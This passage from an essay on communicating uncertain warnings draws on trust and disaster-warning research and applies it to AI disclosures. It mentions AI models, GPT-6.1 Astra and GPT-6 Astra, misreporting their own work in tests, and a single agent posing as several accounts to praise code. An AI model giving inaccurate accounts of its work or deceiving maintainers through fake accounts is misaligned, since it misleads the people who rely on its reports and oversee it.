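| When more will follow | As the investigation continues, with no date |

Researchers sometimes leave out their doubts because they fear that people won't trust an uncertain warning. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range. "Between 5% and 20% of runs" is therefore better than "some runs", as long as the evidence supports the range.

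The experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures and didn't ask anyone to act on a threat, so the disaster research is more relevant to warnings. Mileti and Sorensen concluded that people respond better when a warning tells them what the danger is, who faces it, what to do and by when. People also need to know who issued the warning. Advice to "keep up basic security" is sound but applies to almost any computer threat. A volunteer who maintains a small software project needs more specific advice, such as a reminder that several new accounts praising the same code may belong to one agent.

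Naming who has checked a finding helps readers decide how much to rely on it, especially if the checker could have published a disagreement. Listing what has been left out also helps them decide. Readers will forgive a company for withholding a working attack, but if it doesn't mention the omission, they may assume that they have seen everything or that the company is hiding something worse. A date for the next update gives journalists a reason to wait for it and makes it awkward for the company to let the matter drop. If the alarm turns out to be false, whoever reported the finding should announce that as prominently as the original warning.

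OpenAI could have met all these requirements in one paragraph about GPT-6.1 Astra. It could have said how often GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra each misreported their work in tests, and whether one of its outside assessors had confirmed the results. It could have advised customers to check an agent's activity log instead of trusting the agent's summary. It could also have explained that it was keeping the test tasks private so that future models couldn't learn the answers, and promised the full results by a specific date.
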